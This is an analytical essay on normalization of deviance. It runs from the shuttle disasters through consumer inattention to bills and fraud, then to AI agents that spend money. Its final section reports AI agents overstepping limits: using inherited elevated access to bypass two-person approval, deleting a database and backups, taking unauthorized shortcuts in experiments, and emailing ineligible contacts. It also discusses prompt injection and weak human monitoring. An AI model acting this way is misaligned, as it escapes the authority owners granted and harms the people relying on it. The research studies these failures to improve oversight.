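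A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, but it's a mistake to give it too much weight. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if every launch had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96^24). So nobody could tell from this record alone whether the shuttle was very safe or rather dangerous. A near miss also provides information that a clean success doesn't, as when an engineer finds a burned backup ring and learns that the main one can fail.

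These experiments support one part of Vaughan's account, that each safe return reinforced the belief that the damage was tolerable. They involved individuals making a single decision, so they didn't test whether a group's written standard loosens over several years, or whether budgets and layers of management make it loosen faster.

### Rasmussen's and Snook's versions of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar slide in 1997. He argued that pressure to save money and effort moves everyday work toward the boundary of safe operation. Workers usually can't see the boundary, and each small saving makes sense on its own. NASA's managers measured departures from the standard and approved them, but in Rasmussen's account the slide doesn't require that.

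Scott Snook studied the 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In a 2000 book, he called the cause "practical drift". Each group had slowly adapted the written procedures to its own daily work. This caused no trouble until the groups had to work together, when each assumed the others were still following the rules as written.

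After a case like Vaughan's, an investigator should find a series of approvals in the files, while after one like Snook's they would find a rulebook that nobody had changed and few people followed. Snook's account would fit better if a firm's bookkeeper thought the AI agent checked each supplier, and whoever set up the agent thought the bookkeeper did.

### Hindsight, stretched meanings and thin tests

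Shuttle engineers accepted many faults, but the famous ones are those that ended in disaster, because harmless faults get little attention. Debris damaged the tiles on each of the 112 missions before Columbia's last without causing the loss of a shuttle. To know whether accepting a fault is a warning sign, researchers would need to know how often organizations do so without harm.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied, in the chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, that the comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows they might die. The reply is fair to most of the managers, but some people did see the danger beforehand. Ray called the joint unacceptable in 1977, and in July 1985 Boisjoly warned in writing that a failure could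 cost lives. These warnings don't fully answer the objection about hindsight, though, since engineers may have written equally worried memos about parts that never failed.

The term is now also used more broadly than Vaughan used it. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, applies it to skipped checklists and silenced alarms, each of which makes the next one easier. But people who skip a checklist are breaking a rule they know about, whereas NASA's engineers analyzed the damage and put the decision through a formal review. If the term covers any bad habit that grows, it is less useful for identifying the cause, and different causes need different remedies. A manager can discipline someone for skipping a checklist, but that remedy doesn't fit the shuttle engineers, who were mostly following instructions.

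Researchers have tested the concept less than its popularity suggests. In 2023, Nejc Sedlar and colleagues published a qualitative systematic review of studies of normalization of deviance in high-risk industries. They identified recurring themes that help describe cases, such as production pressure and the absence of bad consequences, but they didn't measure how much either one raises the risk of an accident. A better test would pick organizations before anything had gone wrong, record each time they relaxed a standard, and see whether those that did so most often had more accidents. So far, the theory is a convincing account of two accidents at one agency, with laboratory support for one of its parts.

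### Companies that trust their AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He uses the phrase to mean a gradual and systemic over-reliance on the output of large language models, which run most AI agents. In his view, a sound design treats that output as untrustworthy, because the model may misread its instructions or follow ones that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email (prompt injection).

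*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's central argument. Companies let agents take actions with real consequences, and usually nothing goes wrong. Over time they relax their guard or skip human checks altogether because "it worked last time". Rehberger says they mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security, the same inference NASA drew from safe landings.

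According to daily.dev's short summary, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the essay's evidence includes admissions by Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that their systems are open to prompt injection, data theft and other problems, as well as cases of agents that could wipe hard drives or damage databases. The admissions fit Vaughan's theory in one respect, since the companies had seen the danger and put it in writing, as NASA had.

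But warnings and accidents don't show that anyone's standards have fallen. A company might have released a risky product with a warning from the start and never changed its policy. To show drift, Rehberger would need a record of the same company's checks at different times, such as which actions once required a person's approval and no longer do. The security author Adam Shostack nevertheless endorses Rehberger's claim that "we can observe the drift of normalization occurring in real-time" in Shostack + Associates' *Secure By Design roundup* (2026).

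When Willison wrote about the essay, prompt injection hadn't yet caused economic damage that made headlines, and he wondered whether anyone would care until it did. The lack of a disaster neither refutes nor supports Rehberger's theory, because the theory predicts a long quiet period and a safe system would have one too.

### The owner who widens the rule

Suppose the design firm's agent must ask before it pays more than $50 for an item. It buys a $55 toner cartridge without asking. The owner asks about the purchase, finds that the cartridge works and the price is fair, and raises the limit to $55 to avoid being bothered again. If the agent keeps going 10 percent over each new limit and the owner keeps raising the limit to match, it will reach about $107 after the eighth exception.

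Writing down the original $50 limit wouldn't have prevented the drift, because the owner in this example remembers it and changed it on purpose. The owner was careful enough to look into every exception, but each time they checked whether the purchase had done any harm and never found out why the agent had ignored its limit. NASA similarly worked out how much damage an O-ring could take and kept flying before it fully understood how the joint sealed.

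Some limits should go up. If toner now costs $55 everywhere, the owner has a reason to raise the toner limit, regardless of whether the last purchase caused problems. That reason wouldn't justify letting the agent spend $55 on everything else.

In a larger firm, structural secrecy could make this worse. An employee might record eight exceptions with a reason for each, and a monthly summary might reduce them to "all exceptions reviewed". The owner would be in much the same position as the headquarters officials who saw the one-page chart.

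The comparison with the shuttle is limited because an overpriced cartridge costs the owner money immediately, and anyone can add up the losses. The shuttle cases are closer to purchases that usually turn out well but occasionally go very badly. If the agent starts paying unfamiliar sellers in advance, and one in 20 of them is a fraud, there is a 60 percent chance that the first ten orders will all arrive. An owner who took those deliveries as proof that the sellers were honest, and let the agent pay larger sums up front, would lose more when a seller finally kept the money.

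## Whether people notice slow changes in what they pay

Many people pay a monthly bill without reading it, unlike NASA's managers, who had studied the damage they accepted. Economists have tracked millions of such payments through utility records, toll histories and card transactions. These records are better evidence than experiments with fading photographs in one respect, because people were spending their own money over months or years. But the records don't show what people noticed.

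A customer who keeps paying a bill that has crept up may not have looked at it, may have looked but missed the change because the bill didn't show the old amount, or may have seen the rise and thought it too small to act on. The payments are the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what the customer knew, or find a time when only some customers had to look at their bills and compare them with the rest.

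### Bills that pay themselves

Automatic payment lets people pay a bill without looking at it. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested whether people who sign up for it use more electricity. He used 16 years of records from a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, including more than 14 million monthly household bills, according to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015). He compared the change in customers' electricity use after they enrolled with the change among customers who kept paying by hand. Households on automatic payment used 4 to 6 percent more electricity, and businesses used 8 percent more. Low-income households that joined a plan to spread their seasonal costs over the year used 7 percent more.

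These customers' bills grew because their habits changed, not because the utility charged them a higher price for enrolling. Sexton argues that their habits changed because people who stop seeing a cost behave as if it were lower.

However, customers chose when to enroll. If people tend to sign up when their income rises, they might have used more power anyway. Lott (2017), in *The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation*, tested this with water bills from 149,513 household accounts in Reno, Nevada. Water use rose by 2 to 3 percent after people enrolled in automatic payment. It rose by about 1 percent after they switched to paperless bills, but that effect mostly disappeared once the analysis accounted for automatic payment. The increase was about the same in cheap and expensive homes, which Lott takes as evidence against income as the cause. This evidence is fairly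 weak, because a house's value doesn't change when its owner gets a raise.

The timing in Reno looks like slow drift. After people enrolled in automatic payment, their water use rose gradually relative to other households', and the gap reached a clear 2 percent only after about four years. The few customers who later left automatic payment then cut their use by about 1.8 percent, perhaps because they were seeing their bills again, though a fall in income could also have led them both to leave and to use less water. When the utility asked everyone to save water during a drought, customers on automatic payment used about 6 percent more than the rest. Lott suggests they had become less attentive to the utility's appeals as well as its prices.

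At the average customer's usage and price, 2 percent more water costs a little under 60 cents a month, so anyone who noticed the increase could sensibly have ignored it. But customers who paid by hand had just as little to gain by saving water, so the small amount of money alone can't explain why the two groups differed.

Sexton told Duke Today that for many customers it may not be worth the time to pay attention to electricity prices, however the utility displays them. If so, it is hard to separate customers who don't look from those who judge the change too small to matter, because people skip the bill when they expect to find nothing worth acting on. Skipping it may be reasonable at first, but someone who has stopped looking can't tell when the amounts are no longer small.

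Another part of Lott's dissertation comes closer to testing whether people can look at a bill and miss what matters. Reno's two water utilities merged in 2015. One had printed its price schedule on the bill, which showed that water cost more per gallon above a certain amount. The other had not, and its customers first saw the schedule after the merger. Their average use then fell by more than 3 percent compared with the other group. They had been getting bills all along, so the missing information seems to have mattered. But the two groups were already on different trends before the merger, so the result depends on Lott's adjustment for that difference.

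### Tolls that drivers no longer hand over

Drivers with an electronic tag pay tolls without handing over cash, and Finkelstein (2009), in *E-ZTAX*, asked whether authorities charge more once drivers pay this way. She collected the toll histories of 123 roads, bridges and tunnels in the United States, going back 50 years on average. By 2005, 87 of them had introduced electronic collection. Once they did, their tolls rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than they otherwise would have. Electronic payment took around 14 years to reach its usual share of 60 percent, and by that point tolls were 20 to 40 percent higher than Finkelstein estimates they would have been with cash alone.

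She also surveyed 214 people at an antiques show in western Massachusetts who had come by the turnpike, asking them what the toll was. Of those who had paid electronically, 62 percent said they didn't know and guessed only when pressed, compared with 2 percent of cash payers. Among electronic payers, 85 percent got the toll wrong, compared with 31 percent of cash payers. A telephone survey of people who regularly drove from New Jersey into New York found a similar gap in wrong answers.

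The electronic payers who were wrong about their toll tended to guess too high. In Massachusetts, they overshot by $1.33 on average, when the average toll was about $1.15. If they had simply missed the increases, they should have remembered an old, lower toll. They had no accurate baseline, old or new, which fits drivers who didn't look at the toll better than drivers who looked and missed a change.

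Drivers also responded less to toll increases as more of them paid with electronic tags. When tolls were collected in cash, a 10 percent increase reduced traffic by only about 0.6 percent.

The officials who set tolls seem to have responded to this. They raised tolls less in election years, but this pattern weakened under electronic collection, so Finkelstein infers that increases had become less politically damaging. If she is right, tolls rose partly because drivers tended not to notice the increases. She found no sign that construction projects explained the result, or that traffic, revenue or tolls had been changing unusually before the tags arrived.

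Drivers can be unaware of a price even when it doesn't change slowly. The extra 1.5 points a year is an average across many facilities. A typical facility raised its toll only once every eight or nine years, so the price drivers were unaware of moved in jumps. It is also unclear whether statements would have helped. Finkelstein detected no difference in toll increases between authorities that automatically mailed monthly statements and those that made drivers ask for them, but her estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference.

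### Subscriptions and replaced cards

The price of a subscription often stays the same while the customer's interest fades, so the customer gradually gets less value for the same money. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used replaced payment cards to study how many people keep paying after that point. When a card expires or gets lost, the subscriber usually has to give the company new card details, and so decides again whether to keep the service. The researchers tracked 635,021 subscriptions to ten large American services, all with a card that changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. For every service, cancellations jumped in the month the card changed.

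Cancellations jump when a subscriber gets a new card, which suggests that some people had kept paying for services no longer worth the price to them. Einav and colleagues used the size of the jump to estimate how likely a subscriber was to actively decide whether to keep a subscription in an ordinary month. The average was 18 percent, with a range of 4 to 50 percent across services. At 18 percent, people reconsider a subscription about every five and a half months on average, and 9 percent go a whole year without doing so (0.82^12). At 4 percent, they take about two years on average, and 61 percent go a whole year without reconsidering. In their model, inattention raised sellers' revenue by 87 percent on average.

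The jump could also occur if subscribers think about the charge every month but find canceling too much trouble. With a new card, keeping the service becomes the option that takes effort, so cancellations would rise. A model built on this idea fits the data as well, and gives an estimate of 120 percent for the extra revenue. Einav and colleagues can't separate the two explanations but think inattention probably matters more. They cite a consumer survey in which nearly 90 percent of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average person spent more than three times their first guess. But people who underestimate the total may still have seen every charge.

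In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the paper, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain says he thinks many subscribers, probably most, would not sign up again if the company suddenly ended their subscription. A new card forces them to decide, and a fair number have been paying for something they no longer wanted.

The study also has a little evidence on price rises. Two of the ten services raised their basic monthly price once, by $1 or $2, and another raised its family plan by $1. Einav and colleagues found a negligible effect on cancellations. Some subscribers presumably never saw the new charge. Others may have seen it and reasonably decided that an extra $24 a year was no reason to give up a service they liked. The data can't show how subscribers would have responded to another $2 every few months.

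People do foresee some of this. In a newspaper experiment that Einav and colleagues describe, readers were less likely to take a trial offer if it would renew automatically, which suggests that some didn't trust themselves to notice the renewal later.

### Insurance that costs more every year

British home and motor insurers deliberately offered new customers a low price and raised it a little at each renewal, a practice called price walking. *GI pricing practices market study*, a summary by the consultancy Oxera of an investigation by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that insurers' profit margins rose steadily the longer a customer stayed. In its final report in 2020, the FCA estimated that six million people might be paying £1.2 billion too much, according to About Manchester's *Six million people may be paying £1.2 billion too much*. That is about £200 each, so it is harder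 to argue that the total was too small to bother with, though each year's increase may have been that small.

The gradual increases may not explain why people kept paying, because the insurers chose whom to overcharge. The FCA's later review, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), explains that most firms used complex techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, and took this into account when setting prices. The customers who faced the steepest rises would therefore probably have stayed anyway.

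Many customers didn't know that insurers did this, and those who paid high premiums were less likely to understand how renewing affected the price. This doesn't show whether they had seen their own premium rise. Some may have seen it but given up on stopping the automatic renewal, since some firms made customers telephone to do so.

People who stay with a motor insurer are on average a much lower risk than new customers, so they should pay less, but before the FCA intervened the two groups paid similar amounts. A loyal driver could therefore be overpaying even if their premium had stayed flat for years. Comparing the latest bill with the first one, a fixed baseline, would not have revealed this. The driver needed to know what the insurer would charge a new customer with the same risk.

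Since January 2022, insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would pay as new customers.

| Market | What existing customers paid before the rule | What they paid after it |
|---|---|---|
| Home | £95.38 more than new customers | £49.17 more |
| Motor | £20.76 less than new customers | £109.19 less |

Both gaps moved in the direction the FCA wanted. It investigated individual firms about the remaining differences and mostly concluded that these came from technical errors or had legitimate explanations.

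The rule had a smaller effect on what people paid overall. Insurance prices were rising fast at the time, so Chan and colleagues used a separate statistical analysis to isolate the rule's effect. They estimated that it cut the average motor premium by £6.63, and found no significant effect on home insurance. The motor saving comes to about £1.6 billion over ten years (range £163 million to £3.0 billion), compared with the FCA's original forecast of £2.5 billion. Ending price walking also ended some of the cheap deals for new customers, which loyal customers had helped to pay for.

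One result suggests that some people had noticed the slow increases. After the rule ended price walking, long-standing customers became less likely to leave their insurer, while newer customers became more likely to. If long-standing customers had been unaware of price walking, ending it should have made little difference to how many left. But this evidence is indirect, because other things in the market changed in the same years.

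### Slow rises and sudden ones of the same size

None of these studies compares a slow rise with a sudden one of equal size, so they can't show that slowness itself stops people from reacting. Most of them show that people who don't check what they pay don't react when it changes.

A field experiment at a Canadian self-storage company comes nearer to the question. Damavandi's *Cushioning the Blow* studied price increases for 1,655 customers. The company raised prices by either 5 or 15 percent and gave different customers different reasons, according to Subscription Insider's *The Reason You Give for a Price Increase Can Affect Churn*. Blaming market conditions reduced departures by 29.5 percent compared with giving no reason, while blaming higher costs or promising improvements made no difference. Customers who read these messages knew their price was going up, so this is evidence about how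 people judge an increase they have seen. The experiment also did not compare one 15 percent increase with three smaller ones that reached the same price.

*Optimal Pricing of New Subscription Services* describes a mobile phone trial in which the access fee for one group went up three times. The trial's purpose was to find good prices and measure how demand responded to access fees and usage charges, not to test whether customers tolerate several smaller increases better than one large one.

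A proper test would have to account for timing. Suppose a company wants to raise a monthly price from $20 to $32. It raises the price by $1 a month for half its customers and by $12 at once for the other half. If the jump comes in the first month, those customers pay an extra $144 over the year, while the slow group pays only $78 extra and so has less reason to leave. If the jump comes in the twelfth month, the slow group has already had eleven increases that might have led people to cancel, and the customers who remain may be unusually tolerant. The researchers would need to count everyone who began the trial, including those who cancelled.

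They could also ask a sample of customers what they pay now and what they paid a year ago. Someone who never looked probably wouldn't know either figure. Someone who looked but missed the change would know the current price and think it had always been about the same. A customer who knew both prices and stayed would have judged the rise acceptable, or at least not worth the trouble of leaving.

The first penny-jar study compared a gradual rise with a jump to the same value in the laboratory, but it seems to be the study that failed to replicate. The number of companies that raise prices slowly isn't good evidence that customers miss slow increases either, because companies could do this even if every customer read every bill. Kellogg Insight's *The Slow Drip of Price Increases* describes an economic model by a researcher named Malladi, in which firms don't know how customers will respond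 to a higher price. The firms fear losing customers if they raise it too fast, so they experiment over time.

### Thefts by employees

Unlike utilities and toll authorities, which generally don't hide their charges, an employee who steals tries to keep the owner from noticing. The largest collection of cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 frauds from 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Billing schemes, in which an employee gets the employer to pay false or inflated invoices, made up 21 percent of cases and had a median loss of $90,000.

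Frauds that ran longer cost far more. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, an accounting firm's summary, gives a median loss of $40,000 for those caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. Thieves who start small and take a little more each month could produce these figures, but so could thieves who steal at a constant rate. The longer frauds cost 28 times as much, and they would also have lasted 28 times as long if the short ones typically ran for three months and the long ones for seven years. Senior people may also be able to steal more and hide it for longer. To show that thefts grow by small steps, researchers would need the amount taken in each month of each case.

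A third of the detected frauds lasted less than six months, and 5 percent lasted more than five years. The report leaves out frauds that are still running or were never found, so the typical fraud may last longer than a year.

Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). These figures don't show why the owners had missed the frauds. One owner may never have opened the accounts, another may have read invoices the thief had made look ordinary, and another may have noticed a small discrepancy and let it go. ACFE also reports that organizations with anti-fraud controls had lower losses and found frauds sooner, though they may also be more careful in other ways.

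Unlike someone who reads only the accounts, employees can see what the money bought. A warehouse worker knows whether a delivery arrived, even if the invoice is in order. At the design firm, whoever loads the printer may well be the first to notice that the paper has changed.

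## AI agents that spend money and the owners who watch them

The design firm's agent drifted only because the example required it. A real agent might keep buying the right paper for years, in which case it wouldn't matter whether anyone checked the printer. Some researchers have looked for drift in AI agents and others have studied how closely people supervise these agents, but hardly anyone has studied the two together.

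### Recorded cases of drift

The largest count of real cases is in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It draws on two public databases of AI incidents and covers 695 incidents in which a deployed agent failed the people using or encountering it. Its broad definition of an agent includes chatbots. The paper sorts the failures into 12 overlapping types, including accumulated behavioral drift, in which an agent's behavior moves away from its intended role, or from what the user currently wants, over repeated interaction. This drift was found in 56 incidents, or 8 percent.

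In 43 of the 56, the agent had low autonomy: a person took part at every step. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for instance, became racist and abusive within 16 hours of its release as it adapted to what users wrote. In the other 13, the agent decided and acted by itself, as a purchasing agent would. These counts don't show that autonomy protects against drift, because nearly two-thirds of all the incidents involved low autonomy. Wang and colleagues also draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because the databases hold only reported incidents.

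One of the 13 involved money. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give goods away, until it had set prices to zero and bought, among other things, a live fish. The business went broke. The agent gradually moved away from its goal of making a profit, but it did so because its customers wanted free snacks. An office-supply agent deals with sellers, who would also gain if it became less careful with the owner's money.

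Wang and colleagues have a separate category, overextension of delegated authority, for permissions that a user granted for one purpose and that gradually extend to other activities. It applied to 44 incidents, 16 at low autonomy and 28 at high. In December 2025, for example, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. The access let it bypass the rule that two people must approve such changes, and it took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

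This can happen even if the agent's conduct doesn't get worse. Suppose the design firm's owner gives the agent a card number to buy paper and coffee, and nobody withdraws it. A year later the agent uses the card to renew software the office relies on. The renewal may be sensible, but the owner never decided that the agent should buy software.

Sudden mistakes are much easier to report. When a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31 instead of listing the options. Anyone who sees that charge will remember that they didn't order eggs. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot repeatedly sent out technicians in error. Staff noticed and tried to stop it, but it kept sending technicians, at substantial cost. So people can notice overspending at once and still fail to stop it.

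An agent that moved from buying $4 eggs to buying $6 eggs over a year would probably never appear in a database. Somebody noticed each of the 56 cases in the collection, so they can't show how common unnoticed drift is. Nobody can calculate an incident rate from them either, because the number of agents that ran without incident is unknown. The search also missed some reported cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 in all.

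### Drift in simulated agents

To measure how far an agent drifts from its goal under pressure, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had standing instructions to pursue a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails from colleagues and investors in favor of a competing goal, such as profit, but never an instruction to switch.

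Their drift score is the share of the budget that a model put into the right stocks without this pressure, minus the share with it. A drop from 80 percent to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, the models scored 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was lower emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal removed most of the drift.

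The models were worse at returning to a goal after pursuing a different one. In another version, they had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64. The models were more likely to keep old investments than to make new ones of the wrong kind. The design firm's agent does much the same when it keeps ordering from the national chain after the mill has paper again.

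Arike and colleagues' results also suggest that the models drifted because they were continuing patterns in the session's record, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the detour with a single word fragment repeated to the same length, the models mostly drifted much less, which is evidence against the idea that instructions lose influence simply because the record grows longer. When they filled the detour with nonsense replies in the model's own name, drift grew with the number of replies. If purchasing agents also continue such patterns, each order of the wrong paper gives the agent another example to follow.

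Those four models are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, gave its record to the newer models, and had them run the fund for ten more quarters. Several carried on in the wrong direction. Across all the tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

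An owner who replaces an old agent with a better one may therefore keep the old one's habits, if the new agent works from the old order history. The new agent would be like the manager who arrives in month 18 and assumes the current basket is the firm's usual one. However, the agent can be shown the original instructions at every order, while the manager may never have seen them. But in Menon and colleagues' tests, some models seemed to identify the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. For example, they put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held.

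More capable models don't always stay within their permissions, either. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks. Each task had a proper solution and a tempting shortcut that the agent had no permission to take. For instance, an agent drafting a routine email could search a manager's mailbox for more background. The more capable models overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Weaker models overstepped less, partly because they got less done. In 86 percent of the tasks analyzed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping, so the shortcut was usually avoidable.

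These percentages don't describe everyday use, because Cao and colleagues designed the shortcuts to be tempting and generally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had taken one. Their "drift" also happens within a single task, not over months. Their results do show that an agent can exceed its authority without an attacker or a bad instruction, just because the extra step looks useful.

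Vague instructions make this worse. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), an agent at a simulated Hong Kong investment firm had to email clients a quarterly update. Only 14 of the firm's 415 contacts were eligible. A manager sent six messages pressing for more recipients but never told the agent to ignore the rules. When the agent's instructions didn't say who was eligible, it emailed ineligible contacts in 13 of 15 runs, and once reached 220 people. When the instructions did say, it did so in four of 15 runs according to the paper's results table, or two according to its summary.

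In all 15 runs, the agent ran at least one search that dropped an eligibility rule, even though its instructions were clear. Usually it didn't email the people it found. An owner who saw only the sent messages would have thought nothing was wrong, but one who read the search log would have seen the agent searching outside the rules. This comparison used one older model, so the exact rates may not apply to other models, but most small firms probably do leave some rules unwritten.

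*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports more alarming figures, but all its rates come from simulation. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the share of tasks that agents complete successfully falls from 87.3 percent to 50.6 percent. Rath modeled 847 workflows and simulated even the human interventions, so the results follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure how many deployed agents drift or how soon.

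Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several proposed measures and calls them early and non-standardized. The experiments suggest that recent models can resist a good deal of pressure when given a clear goal, but that a bad record or a vague instruction can still cause them to drift. None of the experiments followed a real purchasing agent through a year of orders.

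### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Supervisors have the same difficulty with agents as with slow change, because nothing may draw their attention to a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more it had a silent flaw that the automatic checks didn't catch, and in the other two it failed the checks visibly, with a comment explaining the problem. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

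People readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws with usable results, or 39 percent. The researchers traced what people did in each task and found that most of them had not simply accepted the agent's work.

| How far people got with the 71 silent flaws | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
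| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognized the flaw from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 (and 2 more by other routes) |

The largest loss came from checks that could not have revealed the flaw. In one task, the agent wrote a billing tool that ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people had the evidence on the screen and didn't see what it meant.

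People's confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a silent flaw. Those who missed one rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases, and those who fixed one were only slightly more confident on average. The students who missed the turning dot pattern were just as confident. Time was a better indicator, since people spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they caught the flaw and about six on those where they missed it.

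After the researchers showed people their results halfway through, the share of silent flaws people fixed rose from 28 percent to 51 percent, although practice may account for some of the improvement. The effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off fast. People fixed 12 of the 24 silent flaws that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so this is a hint at best. But it's worrying for slow drift, because the owner would see months of orders that look fine.

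Dissanayake and colleagues studied short coding tasks, and some participants said the stakes felt too low to bother. An owner has real money at risk and needs no training to judge coffee. But the participants had the requirements in front of them, and each flaw was fully present from the start. An owner reading a monthly statement usually has neither advantage. The experiment shows that a person's having checked and feeling confident is poor evidence that they found a problem, but it doesn't show how many owners would miss a drift in spending.

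### What happens to supervision with experience

People also change how they supervise as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. New users turned off all these requests in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

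One reading is that people's attention fades as they see the agent do well, so they stop checking its actions in advance and step in only when something is obviously wrong. Some users describe themselves this way. One told Dissanayake and colleagues, in interviews before their experiment, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Rehberger argues that companies may become less careful for the same reason.

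The other reading is that experienced people direct their attention better. They no longer approve every harmless step, so they have more attention left for the moments that need it, and they know the agent well enough to recognize those moments. Anthropic leans toward this view and takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. It also reports that from August to December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Checking less can be reasonable if the agent is making fewer mistakes.

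We can't tell from the usage figures which of the two is right. People who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even if people paid no more attention than before. The increase is also modest, from one turn in 20 to one in 11, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, and neither figure includes mistakes that nobody caught.

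For slow drift, users' reasons for interrupting an agent matter more than how often they interrupt. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In each case, something on the screen had prompted the user. An order for paper that closely resembles last month's wouldn't prompt anyone to interrupt. So even people who direct their attention well may miss slow drift, because they look at things that seem wrong.

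Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take the pessimistic reading much further. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests (approval fatigue). Users also lose the skill to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, since operators get less practice as a system improves and so are less prepared when it fails.

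Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from studies of chatbots and coding tools. The coding experiment supports them only in part. People who often delegated work to agents caught about as many silent flaws as people who rarely did, so heavy use hadn't noticeably made them worse at checking. Skill at the task did matter. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the flaws, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If skill is what matters, an owner who still knows the paper trade could delegate for years and remain a good supervisor. An owner who never knew what good paper is like, or has forgotten, would be at greater risk.

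Many owners will probably supervise by approving purchases one at a time. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would hand routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase alone. Approval would have stopped Operator from buying the eggs. It is much less suited to catching slow drift, because an owner could read each request carefully and still approve every one.

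### The case that owners would notice

Spending is arguably the easiest part of an agent's work to supervise. Each payment leaves a record of the amount, date and recipient, so the owner can compare totals without understanding how the agent works. The owner also has more reason to look than someone in a laboratory study, because the money is their own.

Slow drift also gives owners time to catch it. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. If an agent's bill instead rose by $20 a month, an owner who checked the figures only twice a year would find after the first six months that it had overspent by $420 in total. That's annoying but not a disaster, and it takes only a few minutes to discover, so owners can check occasionally rather than watch constantly.

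Software can also monitor an agent's spending, and it doesn't get bored. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested automatic checks on simulated payments by AI agents. The checks flagged 89 percent of the cases in which an agent's payments rose step by step, and only 6.5 percent of honest cases. The test included only 26 cases of rising payments, so the true detection rate could be much lower, and the researchers work for the company that makes the software. Still, the checks did far better than people did at noticing slow changes in pictures.

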